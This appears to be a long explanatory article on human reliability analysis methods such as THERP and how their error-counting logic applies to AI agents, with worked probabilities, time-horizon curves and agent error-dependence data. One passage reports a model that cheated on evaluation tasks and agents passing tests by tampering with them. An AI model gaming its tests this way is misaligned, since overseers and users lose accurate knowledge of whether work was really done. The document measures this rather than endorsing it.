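# Human reliability analysis methods as templates for cataloguing machine errors

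## What human reliability analysis is and how it came about

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of engineering methods that identify the errors people may make in a task and estimate how likely those errors are. Engineers first developed it for assembling nuclear weapons, then for running nuclear power plants, and later applied it to oil production, air traffic control and medicine. AI systems now carry out some tasks from start to finish, and HRA is an obvious template for cataloguing their errors. However, engineers designed HRA around people, and some parts of it depend on that more than others.

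### Human error and its probability

HRA uses the term "human error" more narrowly than ordinary speech, where it usually means that somebody is to blame. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the draft of what became the field's standard manual, define an error as an action outside the limits of tolerable performance, where the system sets the limits. An operator who answers an alarm in 2.3 seconds one day and 3.1 seconds the next has varied, as people always do, but has made no error if both times are within the plant's limit. If the limit were tightened to three seconds, the same 3.1-second response would be an error.

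Human errors include leaving out a step (an error of omission) and doing a step wrongly (an error of commission). Swain and Guttmann also include unnecessary steps, steps done out of order and steps done at the wrong time, which they regard as special cases of commission.

The definition also separates an error from its consequences. An operator who knocks over a cup of coffee makes the same error whether it lands, by luck, on the floor or on the control panel. Swain and Guttmann want "no-cost" errors, such as the spill on the floor, to be recorded because the next spill may hit the panel.

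The Handbook argues that the situation is to blame for most errors in a well-defined workplace. When maintenance staff skip a written procedure, the analyst should ask why, and nearly always finds that the procedure is awkward to use. Deliberately breaking a rule still counts as an error if the person believed that doing so was correct or an improvement. Sabotage does not count, because the Handbook covers people who mean to do the right thing and sometimes fail.

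The basic measure is the human error probability (HEP):

HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

Suppose operators at a plant open or close a certain kind of valve 1,000 times and choose the wrong valve three times. The human error probability (HEP) is 3/1,000, or 0.003, and the reliability of the task is 1 − 0.003 = 0.997. The denominator is the number of opportunities for error, not the number of hours worked. With only three errors, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.0006 to 0.009, a more than tenfold range.

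Swain and Guttmann give most of their estimates with bounds, such as 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02), and they put the chance that the true value lies outside the range at about 10 per cent. Few of their figures come from direct counts. Most are what they call derived data, which they extrapolated from more or less similar tasks or settled by their own judgement.

### Why risk assessment needed a number for the operator

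HRA took its present form as part of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a way of calculating how likely a complex system is to fail and how bad the failure would be. The analyst draws the possible sequences of events as a tree. At each branching point, something such as a pump or valve either works or fails. If each branch has a probability, the analyst can calculate the probability of each end state, such as a reactor core without cooling.

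For pumps and valves, engineers could draw on test results and failure records. But many branches of the tree depend on a person, and an analyst who leaves those blank gets no answer or a misleading one. In an invented example, emergency cooling needs a pump to start and an operator to open a valve. The pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the operator three times in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (0.999 × 0.997), or about 0.004. An analyst who left out the operator would report 0.001, about a quarter of that.

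In *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design*, Boring describes how operators and hardware can compensate for each other's failures. An automatic venting valve may limit the damage when an operator fails to regulate pressure, and an operator may step in when the hardware fails. To represent either case, the analyst has to place human and mechanical failures in the same tree and express them in the same units. Early HRA, according to French, therefore treated the human like any other component that could fail.

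### From weapons assembly to nuclear plants

The work began at Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Alan Swain, a psychologist there, described the method at length in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, a monograph the laboratory published in August 1963. Swain (1963) notes that Sandia had applied the general procedure to a nuclear weapon system some ten years earlier. By 1963 it was called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) and had five steps: define the system failure of interest, list the human operations, predict an error rate for each, work out the effect on the system, and recommend changes. The analyst repeats the steps until the remaining risk is acceptable.

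Historians usually date human reliability analysis from a Human Factors Society symposium in New York in November 1962. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) credits Swain with a paper there that introduced THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The published record suggests more of a group effort. The two main papers in *Human Error Quantification* (Swain, Altman and Rook, 1963) are by James Altman of the American Institute for Research and L. W. Rook of Sandia, while Swain chaired the session and wrote the summary. Swain's own monograph traces the method to a talk that Rook gave early in 1962.

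Through the rest of the 1960s Swain and his colleagues collected error data, mainly from weapons assembly, in the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank. A paper on the bank appeared in the proceedings of a 1967 symposium, edited by Blanchard and Harris. In 1969 Swain discussed nuclear power applications with Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher at the Risø laboratory. The method reached a wide public in 1975 through the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assessment of accident risks at commercial reactors. Swain and Guttmann were the study's human reliability analysts. Because the study printed only summaries of their work, readers had trouble seeing where the error probabilities came from, and the Handbook was meant to explain this.

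The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown in March 1979, before the final version of the manual was ready. Swain and Guttmann cite the accident, along with an earlier one at Browns Ferry in Alabama, as evidence that people at nuclear plants start accidents, make them worse and also contain them. Calls for regulation based on calculated risk grew after Three Mile Island, and HRA grew with them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, the final version of the manual, came out in 1983. Its stated aim was to supply much of what an analyst needs for HRA within a PRA.

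Many other methods followed. Swain produced a shortened THERP in 1987, the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program procedure, because the full version needed so much expert time. Others started from scratch or simplified further. More recently, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, added a general method, IDHEAS-G, with its own compilation of human error data.

The number of methods depends on what one counts. Boring puts it at 39, citing a review for the British Health and Safety Executive, but the review's own summary gives different figures. In that review, *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, Bell and Holroyd (2009) found 72 tools and acronyms. They set aside 37, some of which were databases or aids for planning crew numbers, examined the other 35, and judged 17 potentially useful to regulators of major hazards.

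### Three phases and two generations

Despite their number, most of the methods follow the same outline. Boring divides it into three phases:

1. Model the task. The analyst breaks a sequence of events into smaller units. No agreed standard fixes how small they should be, which makes results from different methods hard to compare.
2. Identify what might contribute to error. The analyst picks out performance shaping factors (PSFs), the conditions of the person, task or setting that raise or lower the error probability, such as time pressure or unclear instructions. Some methods use a single factor and others as many as 50.
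3. Quantify. The analyst calculates an HEP for each action, commonly by taking a tabulated starting value, the nominal error probability, and adjusting it for the conditions. Values run from 1 in 100,000 up to 1, for certain failure. Skilled actions usually start between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

His earlier paper reverses the order of the first two phases. It includes the task breakdown in identification and uses "modelling" to mean adding the human action to the risk tree alongside the hardware. The work is much the same in both versions. An analyst may also stop before the third phase, with a purely qualitative account of what could go wrong and why, which is closer to a catalogue than to a forecast.

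Writers on HRA sort the methods into generations, though they disagree about the dividing line. Bell and Holroyd describe first-generation methods, such as THERP, as splitting a task into parts and then adjusting each part for factors like stress or equipment design. Critics say these methods neglect the wider context, the organisation, and errors of commission. Second-generation methods, which date from the 1990s on, were meant to address those gaps. ATHEANA, developed by the NRC, is used to find situations that make a wrong action likely, and CREAM, developed by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, starts from the operator's thinking.

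When Bell and Holroyd wrote, nobody had empirically validated the second-generation methods. Only one of the four best-known was in regular use, at the French utility that had developed it. The older methods were still widely used.

Boring is sceptical about the generation labels. Authors variously separate the first generation from the second by how methods treat cognition, context or errors of commission, or by when they were developed, so the same method can fall into both. SPAR-H, a simplified 2005 descendant of THERP, includes a model of human information processing, which makes it second-generation by the cognition criterion, but it gives little weight to the distinction between omission and commission. Boring also notes that the Handbook already discusses cognition, context and commission. "Third generation" is defined even more loosely. Bell and Holroyd use it for updated versions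 of first-generation tools, while Boring uses it for computer simulations of human performance. For a catalogue of machine errors, a method's generation matters less than how much the method assumes about the operator's mind, and methods built on a theory of human thinking assume the most.

### Machine operators

From here on, "machine operator" means an AI system that carries out the steps of a task itself, as a driver, control-room operator or clerk would. Ordinary HRA can treat a program that only advises a human clerk as part of the clerk's equipment. But if the program files the form itself, it takes the clerk's place in the analysis.

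The most common general-purpose kind is the language-model agent. It is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. By itself, the model can only produce output, so developers surround it with ordinary software that gives it a task and tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company database. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task ends or the software stops it.

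A model's context is the text available to it at any moment, and its length is limited. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, in which they work through the task before or between actions. An analyst can read the trace, but it may not accurately record what produced the action.

The definition of error carries over easily to such a system because it refers to the limits of the task, not to a mind. If an agent updates 1,000 customer records and enters three wrong addresses, its error probability on that task is 0.003, calculated as it was for the valves. This probability applies to a particular model with particular instructions, tools and surrounding software, and changing any of them may change it. A plant that retrains its operators has a similar problem, but switching to a new model is more like replacing the entire workforce overnight, which a plant does not usually do.

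### Borrowing a method and borrowing its numbers

HRA provides tables of probabilities and procedures for analysing a task. Anyone who wants to catalogue machine errors can use the procedures without the tables.

Swain's team had similarly adapted an existing method, but from hardware to people. Swain writes that there was "nothing basically new" in THERP's five steps, which were those of an ordinary reliability study applied to people. The engineers kept the logic they had used for components but needed new data, because the failure rates of switches and relays don't measure how reliably people operate them.

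Those data were closely tied to the human body and the conditions of measurement. One of Swain's main sources was a data store that Altman's group had compiled at the American Institute for Research. It lists a success probability of 0.9997 for reading a label in print at least a fifth of an inch high, and 0.9994 when the print is an eighth of an inch high. Neither figure applies to an agent that receives the label as a string of characters, because the string has no print size. Researchers could still measure which features of the input make such an agent more likely to misread it.

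Even for people, error rates from one setting could not be applied directly to another. Swain warned that error rates from university laboratories were often at least a hundred times those of real operations, partly because experimenters made their tasks hard so that they would get enough errors to study. To correct for this, the compilers of the data store multiplied laboratory error rates by roughly 0.008, so that a 5 per cent error rate in an experiment became 0.04 per cent in the field. That factor can't be assumed to hold for a machine in the operator's role, because its test tasks may be harder or easier than its daily work, and the difference would have to be measured.

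Swain and Guttmann allowed an analyst who had no direct count of errors for a task to borrow an error probability from another task if the two called for similar behaviour, even if the equipment looked different. The rule depends on a human performing both tasks, so that similar demands should produce similar error rates. If a machine performs one of them, the similarity of the tasks no longer supports that inference. Swain made modest claims for the tables even when they were applied to people. He told Boring in 2008 that he "was not Moses coming down from a mountain" with them, and that he had been disappointed by how little research had gone into better data.

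## Dividing a task into steps and giving each an error probability

THERP splits a task into steps, gives each possible error a probability and combines the results. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) set out the working instructions and apply them to one example, the emergency procedure for a small leak of reactor coolant.

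### From a written procedure to a list of errors

The analyst first visits the plant and asks an operator to talk through the procedure, continuing to ask questions until the analyst could do the task or at least follow it fully. This reveals things the written procedure omits. In Bell and Swain's example, one step sends operators to a second procedure, which the operators said they knew too well to look up. Because the operators would be working from memory, the analysts added forgetting the second procedure to the list of possible errors.

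The next step is the task analysis, a table with a row for each action. Each row lists the equipment and its location, what the operator must do, what shows that the action has worked, and the likely errors. Bell and Swain define a task as an amount of activity that the operator sees as a unit or that the system needs as a whole, so how finely to divide the work depends partly on the operator. Operators at this plant regarded adjusting four valves as one job and would forget all four or none, so a single error of omission covers the set. The analysts listed a selection error, meaning choosing the wrong switch, only for the fourth switch, because no other had a similar switch next to it.

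The plant's layout determines many of these decisions. One valve stands alone in a stairwell, so nobody can mistake it for another. Four switches are on a wall among dozens that look the same, so each gets a selection error.

The analyst seldom considers actions that no step calls for. The table may include "selects the wrong switch", but the analyst doesn't usually predict which switch the operator will choose or how that will affect the plant. This gap is more serious when the operator is a machine with access to a command line, because it can delete files or change settings that no step mentions.

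### The event tree

The analyst then draws the possible errors as a tree, in the order in which they could occur. Each fork represents one possible error, with success on the left and failure on the right. By convention, lowercase letters stand for success and capitals for failure, so the path "abC" means that the operator got the first two steps right and the third wrong. Every probability after the first is conditional on the outcomes of the earlier steps. THERP has separate rules for cases where one error makes the next more likely.

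One part of Bell and Swain's procedure makes a convenient example. The operator has to keep the reactor coolant within safe limits, in three steps:

1. Read the pressure from a chart recorder.
2. Read the temperature from a digital display.
3. Compare both with a curve on a printed graph, and adjust the heaters to stay within it.

The operator may also forget the whole task, which makes four possible errors. Bell and Swain leave out turning a heater switch the wrong way, because the operator would see the effect almost at once. The starting values come from the 1983 Handbook:

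| Possible error | Nominal error probability | Range | Probability of failing at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the task | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.03 | 0.0100 |
| Misreads the chart recorder | 0.006 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.99 × 0.006 = 0.0059 |
| Misreads the digital display | 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.99 × 0.994 × 0.001 = 0.0010 |
| Misreads the graph | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.03 | 0.99 × 0.994 × 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.0098 |

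Adding the probabilities of the four failure paths gives about 0.027, or roughly one failure in 37 attempts. Subtracting the product of the four success probabilities from 1 gives the same answer. Multiplying all four error probabilities by five, as Bell and Swain do for monitoring tasks under moderately high stress, would raise the total to about 0.13.

An analyst has to know the tables well to choose the first value, 0.01. It is the probability of leaving out an item from a written procedure that has more than ten steps and no boxes to tick. The analysis covers fewer than ten steps, but the value for long procedures applies because the operator is working through the whole document.

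The ranges come from the error factor, which is 3 for all four entries. The tabulated probability is the median of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of high values. Dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying by it gives the 95th. Bell and Swain stress that these bounds are based on judgement, not statistical confidence limits. The long tail raises the mean to about 1.25 times the median for an error factor of 3 and about 2.7 times for an error factor of 10. Analysts can convert medians to means before entering them in a risk assessment. In the example, this raises the total from 0.027 to about 0.033.

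Some errors cause a failure only in combination. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the American nuclear regulator (Kelly and Boring, 2009), gives the example of operators isolating the reactor's coolant system. They must restore two power supplies and then close either of two valves. They fail the task if they don't restore both supplies, and the probability of failure is 0.01 for each supply. They also fail if they close neither valve. The probability of failing to close the valve is 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the probability of failing to close both is 0.005. The total probability of failing the task is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.025.

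The last step in Kelly and Boring's outline of THERP is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes a value or a branch and recalculates. If the plant replaced the chart recorder with a second digital display, the misreading probability would fall from 0.006 to 0.001 and the total from 0.027 to 0.022. Most of the remaining risk would come from forgetting the task and misreading the graph, so a better graph would help more than another new display. Swain and Guttmann considered their probabilities adequate for comparing designs in this way and for rough comparisons between plants.

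Analysts now use ordinary fault trees more often than THERP's own diagrams. Kelly and Boring also warn that people often misapply THERP by looking up one probability for a whole task without breaking it into steps.

### Why measured probabilities were scarce

The tables assume a plant in normal operation and qualified staff with at least six months in the job, working without protective clothing in tolerable light and noise. Bell and Swain acknowledge a "dearth of actuarial data" on human error even under those conditions. Most entries concern people following rules. Much less was known about how often operators misinterpret what is happening or choose the wrong response, although such errors can matter greatly in an accident.

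In 1983 Swain and Bell expected the regulator's planned data bank, and a programme of exercises in realistic simulators, to reduce the guesswork considerably. Twenty-five years later Swain was disappointed by how little research had been done. The regulator had built databases, but by 2009, according to Kelly and Boring, it no longer supported the one that collected error probabilities from past events and other sources.

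Rare errors are also hard to observe. Boring quotes Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the regulator, as saying that studies would need many more participants, or much longer sessions, to catch them. If 20 operators each performed a step 50 times, an error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would occur once on average, and more than a third of such studies would record none at all. Persensky also blamed HRA specialists for never clearly telling experimenters which values they needed and under what conditions. Experimenters measured things like workload, which don't convert directly into error probabilities.

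Analysts relied on expert judgement when they lacked data on error rates. Kelly and Boring caution that people who know a plant well may be poor at expressing that knowledge as a probability. Two experts can agree about how likely an error is and still write down different numbers.

### Counting a machine's errors

A developer can give a machine operator the same task thousands of times and restore the same starting conditions before each run. If the software also clears the operator's memory, earlier runs give it no practice. The developer can then count errors directly, which Swain could rarely do.

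However, rare errors still need a great many runs. Suppose an agent completes *n* independent runs without failing. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Once that chance drops to 5 per cent, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below *p*. This happens when *n* is about 3/*p*, a result known as the rule of three:

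| Failure rate to be ruled out | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

To support an error probability of 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. At an assumed cost of one dollar and ten minutes per run, 3,000 runs would cost $3,000 and take 500 hours of computing, which the developer could spread over many machines. Completing that many runs is much harder if each lasts a day and an expert has to judge the result. The developer may also have to repeat all the runs for a new version of the agent.

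The rule assumes that runs are independent, which is often a poor assumption. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In 83 per cent of cases, an agent's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent.

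One likely reason is that some tasks suit a particular agent and others don't. Runs launched together may also share a fault in the surrounding software, or the model may produce almost the same output each time. In the extreme case, where all runs of a task have the same result, ten runs of each of 300 tasks give the developer no more information than one run of each. The 3,000 runs would then support a failure rate below 1 in 100 across tasks of that kind, not 1 in 1,000. Three thousand runs of a single task avoid this problem, but the result applies only to that task.

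### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of AI agents don't give an error probability for each step. METR instead estimates how long a task an agent can complete. It tests agents on tasks of many lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs, and fits a curve to the success rates. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. An agent with a one-hour horizon is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the agent may take much more or less time.

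METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S(t) is the chance of success at a task of human length t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

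Half the time is far below what HRA normally deals with, so the obvious question is how much shorter a task must be before an agent can do it reliably. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human task time is the same throughout, provided it has not failed already. Success then declines as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50 per cent horizon, T50, is the half-life:

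S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Ord reasoned that a task is a series of steps, that failing any of them could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps. This is close to THERP's success path, where the analyst multiplies the probabilities of getting each step right. But Ord's model uses a single failure rate for every minute of human work, while a THERP analyst looks up a separate value for each kind of step.

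The model gives a horizon for any success rate:

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of T50 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.0145 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 |

Under the model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 99.9 per cent horizon of about 83 seconds. An agent with a long horizon can therefore still fall well short of the Handbook's better values on all but very short tasks.

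### Testing the constant-hazard model

Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, fits Ord's proposal poorly. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50 per cent horizon was 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes). Ord's proposal implies an 80 per cent horizon of 0.32 × 289, or about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. For tasks of 27 minutes, the proposal implies a 6 per cent failure rate, while METR's curve shows 20 per cent, about three times as high.

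One agent's figures are noisy, but a broader test also contradicted the constant-hazard model. Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, *k*, to describe how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model he examined. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. The AI values clustered around 0.6, while the human value was about 0.37.

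A *k* of 0.6 did not fully account for the Opus 4.5 result. It would give an 80 per cent horizon of about 44 minutes, which is closer than 93 to the measured 27 but still too long. Ord had expected a lower *k* to explain the gap, but the estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. He suspected that there were too few data on any single model.

The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. According to Ord, METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gives a 99 per cent horizon one-twentieth as long. The data don't show which curve is right. An analyst who needs a failure rate of 1 in 100, let alone 1 in 1,000, should measure it on tasks of the relevant length rather than read it off either curve.

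A horizon curve does not by itself show whether the hazard falls during a task, because it compares different tasks rather than following one from beginning to end. In an invented example, an agent has a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and 16 hours on the rest, and its hazard is constant on every task. Its average success rate drops from 100 to 73 per cent over the first hour of task length, but only from 45 to 36 per cent between four and eight hours. The overall hazard appears to fall because, at longer lengths, nearly all the remaining successes come from the tasks with the 16-hour half-life.

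Zhao proves that this can happen with METR's curve whenever β is 1 or less, meaning that the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is about a tenth. Its figures are therefore evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but they are compatible with a constant, rising or falling hazard within each task.

Repeated runs can distinguish these possibilities. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of similar difficulty, so requiring four successes in four runs should cut the 50 per cent horizon to a quarter. With a falling hazard, the horizon should shrink further. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which this requirement shortened the horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average, which suggests a rising hazard.

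Zhao's own estimates point the same way for five frontier models on METR's original tasks, but on the newer set the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. There may also be a less interesting explanation, which is that human time only loosely predicts how difficult a task is for an agent. The agent would then nearly always solve some tasks of a given length and nearly always fail others, so its runs on the same task would agree regardless of how the hazard changes during the task. Zhao argues that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to separate the two explanations.

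A time horizon indicates how often an agent fails at tasks of a certain length, but not at which step or how. For a catalogue of errors, a THERP analysis that assigns one probability to a whole task has the same weakness. An analyst can learn where and how the agent fails only by scoring the steps.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Every count depends on a definition of failure. In a nuclear risk assessment, the engineers who analyse the plant's systems set the failure criteria, and the human reliability analyst uses them. Small differences in wording can matter. At Bell and Swain's plant, to "verify" that a valve is open means to check it and, if it is closed, to open it. An operator who found the valve closed and only reported it would fail the step there, but might pass at a plant where "verify" just means "check".

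With AI agents, the choice of what counts as a failure can change the result enormously. In June 2026 METR published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on its tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Counting cheated runs as failures rather than successes lowers the success rate and shortens the horizon. The two higher estimates are also well above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers its tasks reliable.

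Which of these figures to use depends on the purpose. A company that needs a working program should count a run as a failure if the agent passed the tests by tampering with them. A researcher who wants to know what the agent can do without cheating might leave those runs out, although the remaining tasks may then be easier or harder than the full set. For a catalogue, it is better to give cheating its own branch and probability in the tree, so that readers can calculate the overall failure rate under whichever definition they need.

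## How one error changes the chance of the next, and how errors are caught

Suppose an operator has to open two valves and forgets each of them once in every 100 attempts. If the two omissions were independent, the operator would forget both once in 10,000 attempts. But an operator who treats the valves as a pair will forget both or neither, and so will forget both once in 100 attempts. Swain and Guttmann use a similar example to show how badly analysts can underestimate risk when they multiply error probabilities without checking whether the errors are related. They use the term "dependence" for the degree to which failing one step changes the chance of failing the next.

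### Five levels of dependence

The best way to assess dependence, according to Swain and Guttmann, is to measure it. If people have performed two tasks in sequence often enough, the analyst can compare the error rate on the second task after a failure on the first with the rate after a success. Nuclear plants seldom had such data, so the Handbook offers a model with five levels. The analyst starts with N, the error probability that the second step would have if nothing before it mattered. After a failure on the first step, the probability of failing the second becomes:

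| Level of dependence | Probability of failing after a failure | Value if N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

The three middle formulas move the probability about 5, 15 and 50 per cent of the way from N to certain failure. If N is small, the result depends almost entirely on the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann chose these percentages by judgement, having tried 25, 50 and 75 per cent and dropped them because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. A matching set of formulas lowers the error probability after a success, for example to N/2 at high dependence.

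Even low dependence can greatly change a result. In one worked example, three steps have error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. If the errors were independent, the operator would fail all three steps about 1.5 times in 100 million. With low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two, this rises to about 3 times in 100,000.

The Handbook has no fixed rules for choosing a level. Dependence is usually higher between actions that are close together in time or space, or that serve the same function. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher one. Once the operator has started a written procedure, Swain and Guttmann usually assume zero dependence between its steps.

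Dependence can arise because one error makes the next task harder, or because a common cause, such as stress, affects both tasks. Swain and Guttmann saw little practical use in separating the two. They also left out the opposite case, in which a person takes more care after an error, because they thought it was rare in nuclear plants.

Dependence between errors increases the overall risk when one success is enough, as when a checker can catch an operator's error. But it reduces the risk when every step has to succeed, because the errors are concentrated in fewer attempts.

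### Recovery and the second checker

Recovery means noticing and correcting an error before it causes harm. Kelly and Boring list second checkers, alarms and automatic safety systems as sources of recovery. In an event tree, they draw recovery as a dashed line from the failed branch back to the success path. To account for recovery, the analyst multiplies the error probability by the probability that nothing corrects the error.

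The value of a check depends on its timing as well as its accuracy. In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician tests a backup diesel generator every Monday and has a 0.01 chance of forgetting to put it back in service. An inspector who looks immediately afterwards has a 0.1 chance of missing the omission. There is therefore a 0.001 chance that the generator stays out of service until the next test, 168 hours later. A further check after four days, with a 0.05 chance of missing the problem, would cut the average outage to about 104 hours.

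The equipment can also alert the operator to an error. In another example, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments, all of which appear to need adjusting. If the adjustments are small, Swain and Guttmann assume that the technician makes the first without question but becomes suspicious at the second nine times in ten, so one setup error in ten goes undetected. If the adjustments are large, the technician will probably be suspicious straight away, and one setup error in 1,000 goes undetected.

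A checker is rarely independent of the person being checked. If an operator and a checker each had an error probability of 0.01 and were independent, an error would get past both once in 10,000 attempts. Low dependence raises this to about 6 in 10,000, and high dependence raises it to about 50 in 10,000. Swain and Guttmann consider full independence between the two "most unusual", and they expect dependence to increase with similarity in status, training and responsibility.

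Checking a tax return illustrates how one error can affect the chance of the next. Someone who adds up a column of figures again in the same direction is likely to repeat the original mistake, so dependence is high. Adding the column in the other direction makes dependence low but not zero, because a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. If the person waits a day and starts over, the arithmetic is practically independent, but a misreading of an ambiguous tax rule will probably recur. An accountant who relies on the client's list of expenses can't correct a plausible error in it.

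### Measuring dependence in AI agents

Software records every step an AI agent takes, so researchers can measure dependence in the way the Handbook recommends. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 tasks in a computer terminal, which they call computer use, 565 software repairs, and 102 analyses of biological data. The agents used several models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Computer-use runs averaged 33 steps, software runs 28 and science runs 10, and the longest runs had 200.

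Each step consisted of the agent's reasoning, its action and the response from the environment, such as the output of a command. A step counted as an error only if it met three conditions:

- The agent committed itself to a decision that changed something, rather than just looking at a file.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence that the agent had at the time.
- The decision led away from any path that could still solve the task.

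The second condition makes this definition narrower than THERP's. An agent that edits the wrong file because it reasonably trusted an incorrect label has made no error under this definition, but a THERP analyst would count the edit as an error because it is outside the limits of the task.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, with substantial agreement, and a third settled their disagreements. For software and computer use, Rahman and colleagues also checked and standardised labels for every step from existing datasets. The science runs had no labels beyond the first mistake, so they don't contribute to the step-to-step error rates:

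| Type of task | Error rate after a correct step | Error rate after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Rahman and colleagues don't compare these rates with THERP's levels, but the arithmetic is simple. Using the rate after a correct step as N gives the following predictions for the rate after a wrong one:

| Type of task | N | Low | Moderate | High | Measured |
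|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.030 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Computer use | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Dependence in software engineering lies between moderate and high, and in computer use it is just above high.

Strictly, N is not the error rate after a correct step, because THERP also lowers the error probability after a success. In THERP's formulas, the error rate after a failure exceeds the rate after a success by 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high, whatever the value of N. The measured differences, 0.37 for software engineering and 0.53 for computer use, lead to the same conclusion.

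The Handbook usually assumes zero dependence between steps in a written procedure. That assumption would therefore be far off for these agents, although they mostly planned their own steps instead of following one. About 4.3 per cent of all software steps were wrong. If errors were independent, an agent would complete a 20-step run without error 42 per cent of the time, but the measured step-to-step rates imply 54 per cent. An analyst who assumed independence would predict too few error-free runs, and too few further errors once a run had gone wrong.

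### Do errors cause errors?

The same pattern could appear even if no error caused another. In an invented example, an agent gets 1 per cent of steps wrong on nine tasks out of ten and 50 per cent wrong on the tenth, and the steps within each task are independent. Pooling all the tasks gives an error rate of 3.6 per cent after a correct step and 43 per cent after a wrong one, close to the measured figures for software engineering. The rate is higher after a wrong step because the agent is then probably working on the hard task.

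Run lengths suggest that risk varied between runs. If every run had the same risk at each step, longer runs would be more likely to contain an error, so error-free runs would be shorter on average. In the part of the data that Rahman and colleagues released as a benchmark, error-free software runs were longer than the others, at 36 steps compared with 28. Error-free computer-use runs were only slightly shorter than the others, at 31 steps compared with 35. But length is an imperfect guide, because an error may make an agent stop early or continue longer.

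Some evidence also suggests that earlier errors cause later ones. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to sort the mistakes into new errors and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new errors fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a run to 39 per cent in the last. However, the model inferred these causes after the fact. To test causation, researchers have to change the earlier steps while keeping the task the same.

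In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

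The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition against the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error carried forward didn't count as a new one.

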